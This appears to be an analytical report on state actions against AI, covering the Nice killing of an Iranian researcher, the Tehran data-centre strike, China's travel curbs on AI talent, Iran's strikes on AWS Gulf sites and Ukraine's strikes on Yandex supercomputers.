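No public evidence establishes that a foreign state has killed or abducted anyone because of their work on AI. The closest candidate is the death of Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher whose throat an attacker cut outside his home in Nice on 28 March 2026. French prosecutors have charged a 15-year-old with the murder. *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Iran's state-run Press TV blamed Israel's Mossad intelligence service and alleged a long-term strategy of "scientific decapitation" that had also killed other AI researchers. Iran's recent history makes its suspicion understandable, but according to i24NEWS's *Chercheur iranien assassiné à Nice*, nobody has published evidence of Israeli involvement, and the French authorities had not suggested a motive almost three months after the killing.

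A strike in Tehran a week later certainly hit AI research, though it hurt nobody. In early April 2026, American or Israeli aircraft bombed a data centre at Sharif University of Technology, one of Iran's leading scientific institutions. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) cites an Iranian news agency's claim that the site supported the country's AI platform and thousands of other digital services. The university's president said he was certain the attackers wanted to keep Iran from acquiring AI. His staff had spent two years training Persian-language models there, according to Al Jazeera's *جامعة إيرانية*, an Arabic report from the scene. Classes had moved online, so the buildings were largely empty.

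If the president is right, this was the first known attack by one state aimed specifically at another's AI research. Neither the United States nor Israel had given a reason for the strike when Al Jazeera published its report. The same campaign damaged more than thirty universities, a medical research institute, an optics laboratory and a satellite laboratory, which suggests a broader attack on Iranian science that included AI. Iran was also far from the frontier of AI, so the strike is weak evidence of what a state would do to a serious competitor.

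### China's controls on its own experts

China has begun to treat its leading AI researchers as assets a rival might take. In March 2025, Chinese authorities advised AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists their concerns as data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the advice, said officials also feared the United States might detain an executive and use them as a bargaining chip.

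By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. Founders, researchers and executives at private firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long imposed similar rules on nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies, but extending them to private firms was unusual. Officials decided whom to restrict based on how important they thought each person was to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

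Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reports that in September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the controls cover. The accounts, which rest on anonymous sources, describe a permit system rather than a general travel ban. The responsible ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Even under a permit system, a researcher whose family has to stay behind has a strong reason to come back.

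Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. They allow China to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. This gives officials a legal basis for keeping someone in the country who has not yet faced trial.

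These controls may drive away some of the talent they are meant to keep. The Straits Times notes that ambitious engineers may now leave China early in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to restrict. Chinese firms may also find it harder to recruit people who want to work internationally.

Restricting one's own experts is different from coercing a rival's. China's travel rules limit the freedom of people under Chinese jurisdiction but do not damage any other state's programme, so they are more like a security measure than an attack. The case of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, is harder to classify.

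The AI company Manus began in China in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. China opened an investigation in January. In March its economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. They faced no charges, according to the Financial Times account relayed in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*.

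Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus announced it would continue as an independent company (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*).

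China was dealing with its own citizens, but the dispute was over Manus, a Singapore-based company with an American owner, Meta, and China succeeded in taking the company from Meta. The exit ban may not have been decisive, since Manus still had affiliates registered in China and Meta may have had other reasons to comply. But the ban showed other Chinese founders that moving a company abroad would not protect them from Beijing, at least if they returned to China.

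### Detention as leverage: Meng Wanzhou

The best-known detention of a technology executive in a dispute between states began on 1 December 2018, when Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou at Vancouver airport. Meng was the chief financial officer of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the daughter of its founder. The United States had requested her extradition on charges that she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. A Canadian court released her on bail, and she lived under restrictions at her Vancouver house while she fought extradition.

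Nine days after the arrest, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later charged them with spying offences. Neither had anything to do with Huawei. China denied that it was retaliating, but in June 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman said that ending Meng's extradition case could help resolve the two men's situation. A Chinese court sentenced Spavor to eleven years in prison in August 2021.

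The following month Meng accepted a statement of facts admitting that she had misled the bank, and in return American prosecutors agreed to suspend the case and eventually drop it. She flew home on 24 September 2021, and China released Kovrig and Spavor within hours.

China has always called Meng's arrest political. American officials described it as ordinary law enforcement, and a Canadian judge oversaw the extradition proceedings. Less than two weeks after the arrest, President Trump weakened the American position by saying he would intervene in the case if it would help secure a trade deal with China, which made the arrest look like leverage whatever its original motive.

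China's response helped bring Meng home, though it took nearly three years and she had to make admissions that were useful to American prosecutors. It did not win Huawei relief from American export controls, which became much tighter while she was in Vancouver. Canada meanwhile persuaded more than fifty governments to sign a declaration against arbitrary detention in relations between states.

China put pressure on the Canadian government by detaining two Canadians, neither of them as important to Canada as Meng was to Huawei. A state that wanted to coerce a rival over AI could likewise detain almost any of the rival's nationals within its reach, rather than abduct a famous researcher. Detention suits a limited demand, such as the return of a prisoner, but is much less likely to persuade a government to give up an AI programme that it considers vital to its security.

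AI researchers are unusually exposed to pressure from governments because they travel to conferences, change jobs across borders and often have relatives in another country. Many researchers at American laboratories grew up in China. A government could pressure one of them through parents or siblings at home, without detaining the researcher.

### Whether people are still the bottleneck

An attacker would have trouble crippling a leading AI laboratory by killing or detaining individual researchers. Each of the largest laboratories employs hundreds of them, and their knowledge spreads as they move between companies. Israel killed at least nine Iranian scientists in one day, yet Iran kept enough expertise to recover. If an American or Chinese laboratory suffered comparable losses, its government would probably treat the attack as an act of war, but colleagues and competitors would still know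 most of what the dead had known.

Google's history gives some idea of the effect of losing a few exceptional people. In 2017 eight of its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. All eight had left by 2023, yet Google remained one of the leading developers. But in 2024 it made a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that brought back one of them, Noam Shazeer. Google evidently thought he could do some things better than its remaining staff, although the price also covered a licence to his start-up's technology.

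Mass capture looks even less practical. The Soviet Union could take 2,500 specialists in a single morning because its army occupied the places where they lived. No rival is likely to occupy California or Beijing. Without an occupation, a state can only recruit foreign experts, pressure them through their families or detain the few who come within its reach.

If only a few dozen people understand a new training method, losing them before they have taught it to others could still delay a laboratory by months. Smaller national programmes with few senior experts are more vulnerable than the American or Chinese ones. An attacker would need to identify the crucial people, and the confusion over Rezaeinejad suggests how difficult that can be from outside.

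AI is also starting to take over part of the researchers' work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need independent confirmation. If the trend is real, a laboratory that lost some of its staff could continue more of its research than it could have a year earlier, provided it still had the chips to run its models. The people who choose the research questions and check the results might become more valuable, because each would direct much more work.

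Automation could also let a rival acquire researchers' skills without detaining anyone. In 1946 the Soviet Union had to move engineers and their families across Europe to gain skills that nobody had written down. If a model learns some of the skills that AI researchers now pick up through practice, a thief can take those skills by copying the model's weights.

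## Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A nearby drone strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain.

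The strikes also hurt AWS's customers. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the services that failed across the region.

### The damage

AWS at first reported, without mentioning an attack, that "objects" had struck one Emirati site at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time (4.30 p.m. in the Emirates) and started a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes the notice. (At least one later account puts the strikes before sunrise, perhaps because Amazon's time was mistaken for local time.) The next day AWS attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-fighting had caused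 further damage.

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones", which have separate buildings, power and cooling. A customer who spreads work over several zones can keep running when one fails. But Iran hit two of the three Emirati zones, and one zone in Bahrain had a long power cut, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. About 60 AWS services were disrupted. The zones protect customers well against fires and equipment faults, which rarely affect two sites at once, but an attacker can hit several on the same day.

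The disruption to AWS's Bahrain region worsened in the following weeks. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) cites a Reuters report of a second disruption there in late March, amid drone activity. In April a second zone failed and the whole region went offline.

On 15 September AWS acknowledged that some of the data was permanently lost. According to the notices quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS could not restore anything hosted only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as the loss of data at two facilities, but the loss was probably larger, because the Bahrain region had several zones and a zone can contain more than one data centre.

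Most customers had already moved. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), AWS began advising them to leave Bahrain after the first zone failed in March, so they had some weeks to copy their data before the second failure. The entire Bahrain cloud region has been out of use since the spring because of a near miss in March and further damage by April. AWS has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 and is replacing equipment in the Emirates.

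### Whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site

AWS said that a drone strike "in close proximity" to its building in Bahrain caused the March damage. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia attribute the damage to debris from a nearby strike. But Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had targeted the site deliberately.

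These accounts could all be true, since a drone aimed at the building may have missed. AWS knows roughly where the drone came down but not where its operators were aiming, and Iranian media had a reason to present a near miss as a success. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the two Emirati sites. Iran had been striking targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and was unlikely to hit one data centre by accident, let alone two.

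Iran does seem to have aimed at the Bahrain site later. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *Cloud není připraven na válku*, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps announced on 21 July that it had destroyed the site with missiles in revenge for an American strike on an Iranian nuclear facility. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* also reports a cruise missile strike on the site months after the first attack. By July, though, the Bahrain region had been offline for about three months, so the missiles are very unlikely to have interrupted any customer's work, but they may have destroyed equipment that AWS could have repaired.

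### Was this the first attack on a data centre?

Jarnecki and Sylvia describe Iran's strikes as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, meaning data centres whose owner rents computing to anyone who pays. Nothing published so far contradicts them. Kahn reports a broader belief, that nobody had deliberately targeted data centres from the air in a conflict before. That is too broad, because Microsoft reported in 2022 that a Russian missile had struck a Ukrainian government data centre early in the war there.

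It is unclear whether the United States or Israel attacked Iran's digital infrastructure before Iran attacked AWS. The bombing of the data centre at Sharif University in Tehran came in early April, about five weeks after the AWS attack. Jarnecki and Sylvia mention other American and Israeli attacks, both physical and cyber, but give no dates or places. One of these might have preceded the Gulf strikes by a day. If so, Iran could say it had retaliated in kind, although it would still have been the first to hit a commercial cloud provider serving customers in many countries.

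### Iran's threats to other companies

After the first strikes, Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, published a list of what the Revolutionary Guard considered legitimate targets, including offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. In late March the Guard itself named 18 companies whose operations in the region it might attack. Most were American, including Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and Intel, but the list also named G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser.

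G42 is leading construction of the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt complex near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map purporting to show the Stargate site. The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

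The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides never made peace. They signed a memorandum in June that collapsed within days, and exchanged occasional strikes through the summer and autumn. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, dismissed the latest American reply in the negotiations as "insufficient". He warned that Iran would attack cables, data centres and AI facilities across the region if intense fighting resumed (Associated Press, in Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026).

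The mention of cables makes the threat much broader. A data centre without international links is of little use to foreign customers even if the building is intact, and cutting a cable also affects people who have nothing to do with American technology companies. Kahn counts 17 submarine cables through the Red Sea alone, which carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

Rezaei added that Iran had "not yet" put such facilities on its list of targets, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure*. This is difficult to reconcile with the attacks in March, the list of 18 companies or the Guard's claim about Bahrain in July. He may have meant only the newer AI sites and the cables, or wanted to keep a further threat in reserve.

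In late October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and told governments, investment funds and companies in the region to deny money, land and energy to any AI or data company that helped Iran's enemies. He said those who refused would face "enforcement". On 30 November Rezaei told CNN that Iran would hit the data centres American companies were building in the Middle East if President Trump restarted the war.

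### What Iran was trying to achieve

Fars reported that Iran struck the Bahrain site in March to find out what part such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The concern had some basis, because the American armed forces use AWS. Several news organisations also reported that the forces used Anthropic's Claude model, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran.

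It is much less clear whether any of this work ran in the Gulf buildings. AWS has separate regions in the United States for classified government work, and Jarnecki and Sylvia think it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it hit were serving the American or Israeli military. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and nobody has shown publicly that the strikes interrupted military computing. Iran might have attacked to learn something from what failed afterwards, which would fit Fars's odd wording, but it would still have been attacking without knowing whether the sites ran military systems.

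There is better evidence that Iran wanted to cause economic pain. The Gulf states had spent years presenting themselves as safe places to invest and had attracted American technology companies with cheap energy and land. Jarnecki and Sylvia point out that hitting an American company also threatens the share prices behind much of the American stock market's growth. Rezaei made the same connection in November, when he told CNN that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet". *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports his prediction that attacks on the sites would cause a financial crisis worse than the crash of 1929.

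This prediction is far-fetched. Amazon's shares fell by about 2% after it announced the permanent loss of data in September, according to Centrum.cz. Rezaei has valued the region's cables, data centres and AI facilities at more than $2 trillion, but the major AI projects under construction in the Gulf total somewhat more than $100 billion. His figure is close to the total investment pledged during Trump's 2025 tour of the Gulf, but those pledges covered much besides data centres. Attacks on several large sites would hurt the companies that had paid for the sites and might well frighten investors, but most of the industry's computing would still be in the United States.

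Ghalibaf's message is the clearest evidence of coercion, because he told the Gulf states what they had to do to avoid harm. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* similarly blames the Emirates for making their AI projects targets by hosting American forces. But both came months after the March attack. Iran may have struck AWS along with airports and hotels just to make the war harder on everyone on the American side, and realised only later how much attention the data centres attracted.

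There is little evidence that Iran meant to set back AI development. Its officials began to single out AI facilities, but they described them as valuable property and as military support, and did not say they feared what the models trained there might become. The strikes also did little to slow AI development. No public report identifies an AI training run that they interrupted. Some AWS customers may have been training small models in the region, and others lost access to AI tools for a while, but the Gulf's most important AI site, Stargate UAE, had not yet begun operating.

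An attack on Stargate after it opens could be much more serious. The site is planned to draw one gigawatt, about as much power as Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, now the second-largest known AI data centre in the world. If OpenAI were using Stargate to train a model, an attack could delay that model even if Iran did not intend it to.

### Investment after the strikes

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September six people told Reuters that the authorities were revising the design of the 5-gigawatt campus, and four of them expected a network of data centres around the country instead. The first phase would stay where it was, with extra protection. Officials were considering putting some later sites underground and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and north-east.

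Tehran Times called this "dismantling" the project, which goes well beyond what Reuters found. G42 said work was going as planned, and Reuters could not establish how much the changes would affect costs or the timetable. Khazna, G42's data centre division, still expected to deliver Stargate's first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. OpenAI's commitment is less certain. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease, more than a year after the announcement. The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, though a deal this size could also have stalled for commercial reasons.

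Elsewhere in the Gulf, most construction has continued. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found no broad stoppages by late October. Some projects were late, partly because builders worldwide were competing for the same equipment and partly because the Strait of Hormuz was closed. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, although only $2 billion of this was new. The American government had made the region more attractive by letting G42 and American companies operating in the Emirates obtain advanced chips without export licences.

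If Iran wanted the Gulf states to break with American AI companies, it has so far failed. The Emirates had agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for American technology, so giving in to Iran would mean losing that technology as well. In October their ambassador in Washington repeated that their commitments to the United States were firm.

The strikes may have had more influence on unannounced projects. Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further in the region. He also warned against treating the war as the main influence on the Gulf's AI plans, because companies were waiting to see whether the new data centres would find enough customers. The effect of the strikes is hard to measure because a company that chooses India or Singapore for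 its next site will rarely say that Iran was the reason.

Insurance costs have clearly risen. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners who want protection against it have to buy separate cover, and its price rises and falls with the fighting. EnterpriseAM reports a sharp increase in insurance costs, and the Council on Foreign Relations also notes the trend, but neither says how much data centre owners now pay.

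Gulf states' laws require customers to keep sensitive data inside the country, making it harder to move the data to safety when a war begins. In Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs recommends keeping copies outside the Middle East while retaining legal control over them. Such copies cost far less than a missile battery and would have spared AWS customers much of the permanent data loss in Bahrain.

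### Who would defend the data centres

Some Americans had worried about such strikes before they happened. In June 2025, after Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger criticised plans to build America's largest data centres within easy reach of Iranian drones. He suggested that Congress make the companies building there pay $3 billion a year towards their defence, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025). The United States had spent about that much in each of the previous two years defending its interests in the region against Iran's allies.

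Owners can cheaply hang nets to catch drones or jam their navigation. Systems that shoot down drones and missiles cost far more, and so does building underground. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed putting American AI data centres in the Gulf even before the war, told EnterpriseAM that such measures made the economics of building there look much more challenging. Supporters of the projects could accept his point too, because cheap energy was one of the Gulf's main attractions and spending on defence offsets part of the saving.

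The redesigned Emirati campus would include interceptors and jamming equipment, but two AWS sites were hit on the second day of the war even though the Emirates already had strong air defences. Those defences had reportedly shot down 551 ballistic missiles and 2,265 drones by 10 May. Interceptors are also scarce. Jarnecki and Sylvia list depleting its enemies' interceptor stocks as one of Iran's objectives, and a government that uses some to guard data centres has fewer left for its air bases and airports.

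## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on data centres

The war with Iran drained American stocks of Patriot interceptors and left Ukraine short of them. Russia took advantage by stepping up its air attacks, as the Associated Press reports in *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). In September 2026 Russia began targeting data centres too. Ukraine replied in October with drone strikes on five Russian sites. Two of them housed the supercomputers on which Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, trains its language models. No other case comes as close to an attack on the training capacity of a country's leading AI developer.

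### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dates the increase in Russian strikes on data centres and telecommunications to mid-September. It believes the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reports that between 23 September and 8 October Russia damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, some of them more than once.

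The Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web hosting company, was one of the first to be destroyed. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere at the time. Only about one customer in twenty lost service, because MiroHost had reserved spare capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to a Scientific American article that Interfax-Ukraine published in Ukrainian. An attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district on 25 September killed at least three people, and TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the strikes cut off 100,000 households from the internet.

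Russia's defence ministry said that the data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Some may have, but the companies were commercial hosts with varied customers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* notes that the file-sharing site 1337x also went offline. Russia was bombing bridges, petrol stations, railways and shopping centres in the same weeks, which fits a campaign against the Ukrainian economy as a whole, and nothing suggests that it wanted to slow Ukrainian work on AI.

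### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

| October 2026 | Site | Owner | AI equipment | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Two supercomputers | Whole site stopped |
| Night of 8–9 | Kaluga | Yandex | None of the three supercomputers | Several modules disabled |
| Night of 10–11 | Vladimir | Yandex | One supercomputer | Whole site stopped |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | AI centre, under construction | No effect on services, according to the bank |
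| 18 | St Petersburg area | VKontakte | None reported | Partial loss of service |

Some sources give different dates. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* puts the Kaluga strike first, on the night of 8 October, followed by Sasovo on the 9th and Vladimir on the 10th. That order must be wrong, because Meduza was already reporting the fire at Sasovo at midday on 8 October. Most of the other differences arise because some outlets date an overnight attack by the evening and others by the morning. Sources also disagree on whether Yandex had five or six major data centres.

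Yandex had rehearsed the loss of one data centre but was not ready to lose three in four days. Payments, taxi bookings and online orders failed, and some courts had to postpone hearings. João Tomé of IPinfo, a company that tracks internet addresses, reports in *The Internet Brief #1* that the share of Yandex Cloud addresses answering the company's checks fell to about 30% of normal. Within days Yandex had restored most key services from its other Russian sites. It could not do the same for the supercomputers, which were still out of use on 26 October.

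Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI, said that the Balakovo strike did not affect its operations. But the Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, so there may have been no operations to interrupt. Any damage would instead delay computing capacity that Sberbank was counting on.

### How much computing was at stake

CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026) reports that Yandex's supercomputers survived drone attacks. The three machines, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, went into service in 2021 and use Nvidia A100 chips.

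| Machine | Site | Petaflops | World rank, November 2021 | World rank, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 21.53 | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | 16.02 | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 12.81 | 40 | 161 |

These results imply a total of 3,000 to 4,000 A100s, which for AI training would match roughly 1,000 to 1,300 of Nvidia's later H100 chips. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has more than a thousand times as much compute. The Yandex machines also work independently, so a single training run would normally have used only one of them.

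Sberbank says that Russian developers trail their American and Chinese counterparts by six to nine months, according to a Reuters account in the Free Press Journal. A Kremlin-linked university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations puts the gap at up to three to five years. Sberbank builds its own models and has an interest in making the gap look small. Chip purchases support the longer estimate. Sberbank acquired about 9,000 AI chips in the three years after February 2022, according to an unconfirmed figure that RFE/RL (2025) attributes to a source with inside knowledge of the bank. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, even if they set Russia back further.

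Yandex may have lost some training capacity at its ordinary sites too. Valery Stromov, who heads its voice assistant and smart device business, told Forbes in September that when traffic falls in the evening, an automatic system switches idle servers from answering customers' requests to training models. If any of those servers were at Kaluga, the strike there also reduced training, although the site had no supercomputer.

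### Conflicting accounts of the damage

T-invariant's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) quotes four computing specialists who were convinced that Yandex had lost a great deal. Their main concern was smoke, which could make machines fail even if the flames never reached them. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which fans pull through filters and past the racks. During a fire, the fans can also pull in soot. The carbon in soot conducts electricity, so particles that settle on a circuit board can short-circuit it. Other combustion products corrode the connections.

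The specialists thought cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex had started introducing liquid cooling, which gives more protection in a fire, but the specialists doubted it had converted all its sites.

Yandex said after the first strike that it was assessing the damage and could not confirm whether the equipment was recoverable. On 26 October it announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed and had been moved from their old sites. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company's promise that they would resume training language models once back online. Yandex gave no date for this.

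The specialists were reasoning from the fires and the cooling system. Satellite images showed serious damage to the buildings but could not show the state of the circuit boards inside. Yandex could examine the boards, but it had customers and investors to reassure, and its shares had fallen by about 3% on the day of the first strike. Its statement is a little more believable because a company afraid of another attack has a reason to let the enemy think its machines are already wrecked, yet Yandex announced that they had survived. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, if Yandex counted servers that worked again after a thorough cleaning as "unharmed".

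A new, independently observed benchmark run on each machine would do much to settle the question. The machines' continued presence in the world rankings is weak evidence, because the compilers carry old results forward. Large purchases of A100s, or a large write-off in Yandex's accounts, would point to serious damage. A new Yandex language model would prove little, since the company could have trained it on other servers or on rented Chinese ones.

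Even if Yandex's account is completely accurate, the company lost some training time to the strikes. The two machines at Sasovo were out of use for at least 18 days and the one at Vladimir for at least 15. The delay to Yandex's research could therefore be anywhere from a few weeks to several years, an even wider range than the estimates for Iran's nuclear programme after the 2025 strikes.

Oleg Shakirov, a cybersecurity policy researcher, told Politico that nobody really knew how great the damage was, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. Ukraine may know more than it has disclosed, but it also has difficulty assessing the damage. Anyone can test from abroad whether a cloud service is responding, but a training machine serves no public customers, so it normally wouldn't respond to such a test even if it were undamaged.

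A government that sabotaged a rival's AI programme to delay it would need to know how long the delay would last. It might relax when the rival was a few weeks from resuming work if it overestimated the damage, or attack again and risk a wider war for nothing if it underestimated it. The company that owned the data centre might well deny serious damage whether or not it had suffered any, so its statements would be of limited help. An agent inside the company could report the actual damage, which makes human intelligence as important after the attack as before it.

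The strikes have also made Yandex's supercomputers harder to monitor. Before October their locations were public, and in September staff at Sasovo showed off the equipment and said where they worked. Yandex has not said where the supercomputers are now.

### Was AI the target?

After the Sasovo strike, it was unclear whether Ukraine had aimed at Yandex's data centre. The data centre occupies part of the former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool manufacturer that makes pipe-threading machines, supplies defence companies and is under Western sanctions. Ukraine therefore had a reason to attack Sasta regardless of the data centre.

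The strikes that followed make it very unlikely that the Sasovo strike was an accident. Ukraine hit two more Yandex sites within three days, then one belonging to Sberbank and another serving VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the Sasovo strike, but said the same day, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion." He added that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and that Ukraine was responding. An unnamed senior official told Politico that Ukraine had wanted to show Russia it could hit data centres too.

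These statements describe retaliation and do not mention AI. Politico also reports a military aim of disrupting Russian planning and communications. Yandex was an obvious choice for either purpose because much of Russian daily life depended on a handful of its buildings. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called them "an excellent target" for that reason.

The best evidence that Ukraine cared about AI is that it hit both sites that housed Yandex's supercomputers, as well as Sberbank's future AI centre. But an attacker interested only in disrupting services would probably have chosen the same Yandex sites, and Ukraine also hit VKontakte's data centre, which had no known importance for AI training. Zelensky instead suggested that the strikes had reduced the activity of Russian bots on social media. João Tomé soon cast doubt on this claim by finding that a popular chart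 of "bot traffic" mostly showed the crawler that collects web pages for Yandex's search engine.

Disrupting AI training was therefore most likely incidental, or at most an added benefit. An attempt to find and strike the supercomputers at their new sites would be much stronger evidence that Ukraine wanted to stop the training itself.

Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine, which it had invaded, from striking its data centres. Ukraine was already under heavy bombardment, so it had less to fear from retaliation than a state at peace would. The United States and China have not fought each other directly for decades, so the October strikes are poor evidence that either would risk bombing the other's data centres. The strikes do suggest that nuclear deterrence would protect these sites much less once a conventional war had begun.

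### Replacing the chips

American export controls bar Nvidia from selling advanced AI chips to Russia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has also stopped supplying the country. Russian companies have tried to buy through China and India, but firms there are wary of sanctions. The remaining option is "grey imports", goods that reach Russia through third countries such as Kazakhstan without the manufacturer's consent. RFE/RL reports that these routes deliver chips slowly and in small quantities.

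Russia.Post adds that the grey market mostly offers old models, which keeps Russia two to three years behind. This is less of a handicap for Yandex, because the A100 is itself an old model. If the figure for Sberbank is right, the bank acquired about 3,000 chips a year. At that rate, Yandex would need a little over a year to replace every chip in the three supercomputers, but it might take longer because buyers around the world are competing for AI chips. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, a group of Russian activists, told the Associated Press that he was not sure repairs were possible "in half a year, a year, or even at all".

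Export controls and air strikes reinforce each other. Controls make a rival's remaining chips harder to replace, which makes attacking them more worthwhile, whether or not the country imposing the controls intended this.

Losing chips would not necessarily weaken Russia's forces at the front. Russia.Post argues that military uses of AI, such as guiding drones, need relatively little computing power and that Russia is quite competitive in them.

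### Going underground and abroad

Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground. The Emirates are considering the same for some sites. Earth or rock protects servers well against drones with small warheads, but some power and cooling equipment usually has to stay on the surface. Burying a few rooms of government servers is also much easier than burying a large training cluster, which produces far more heat.

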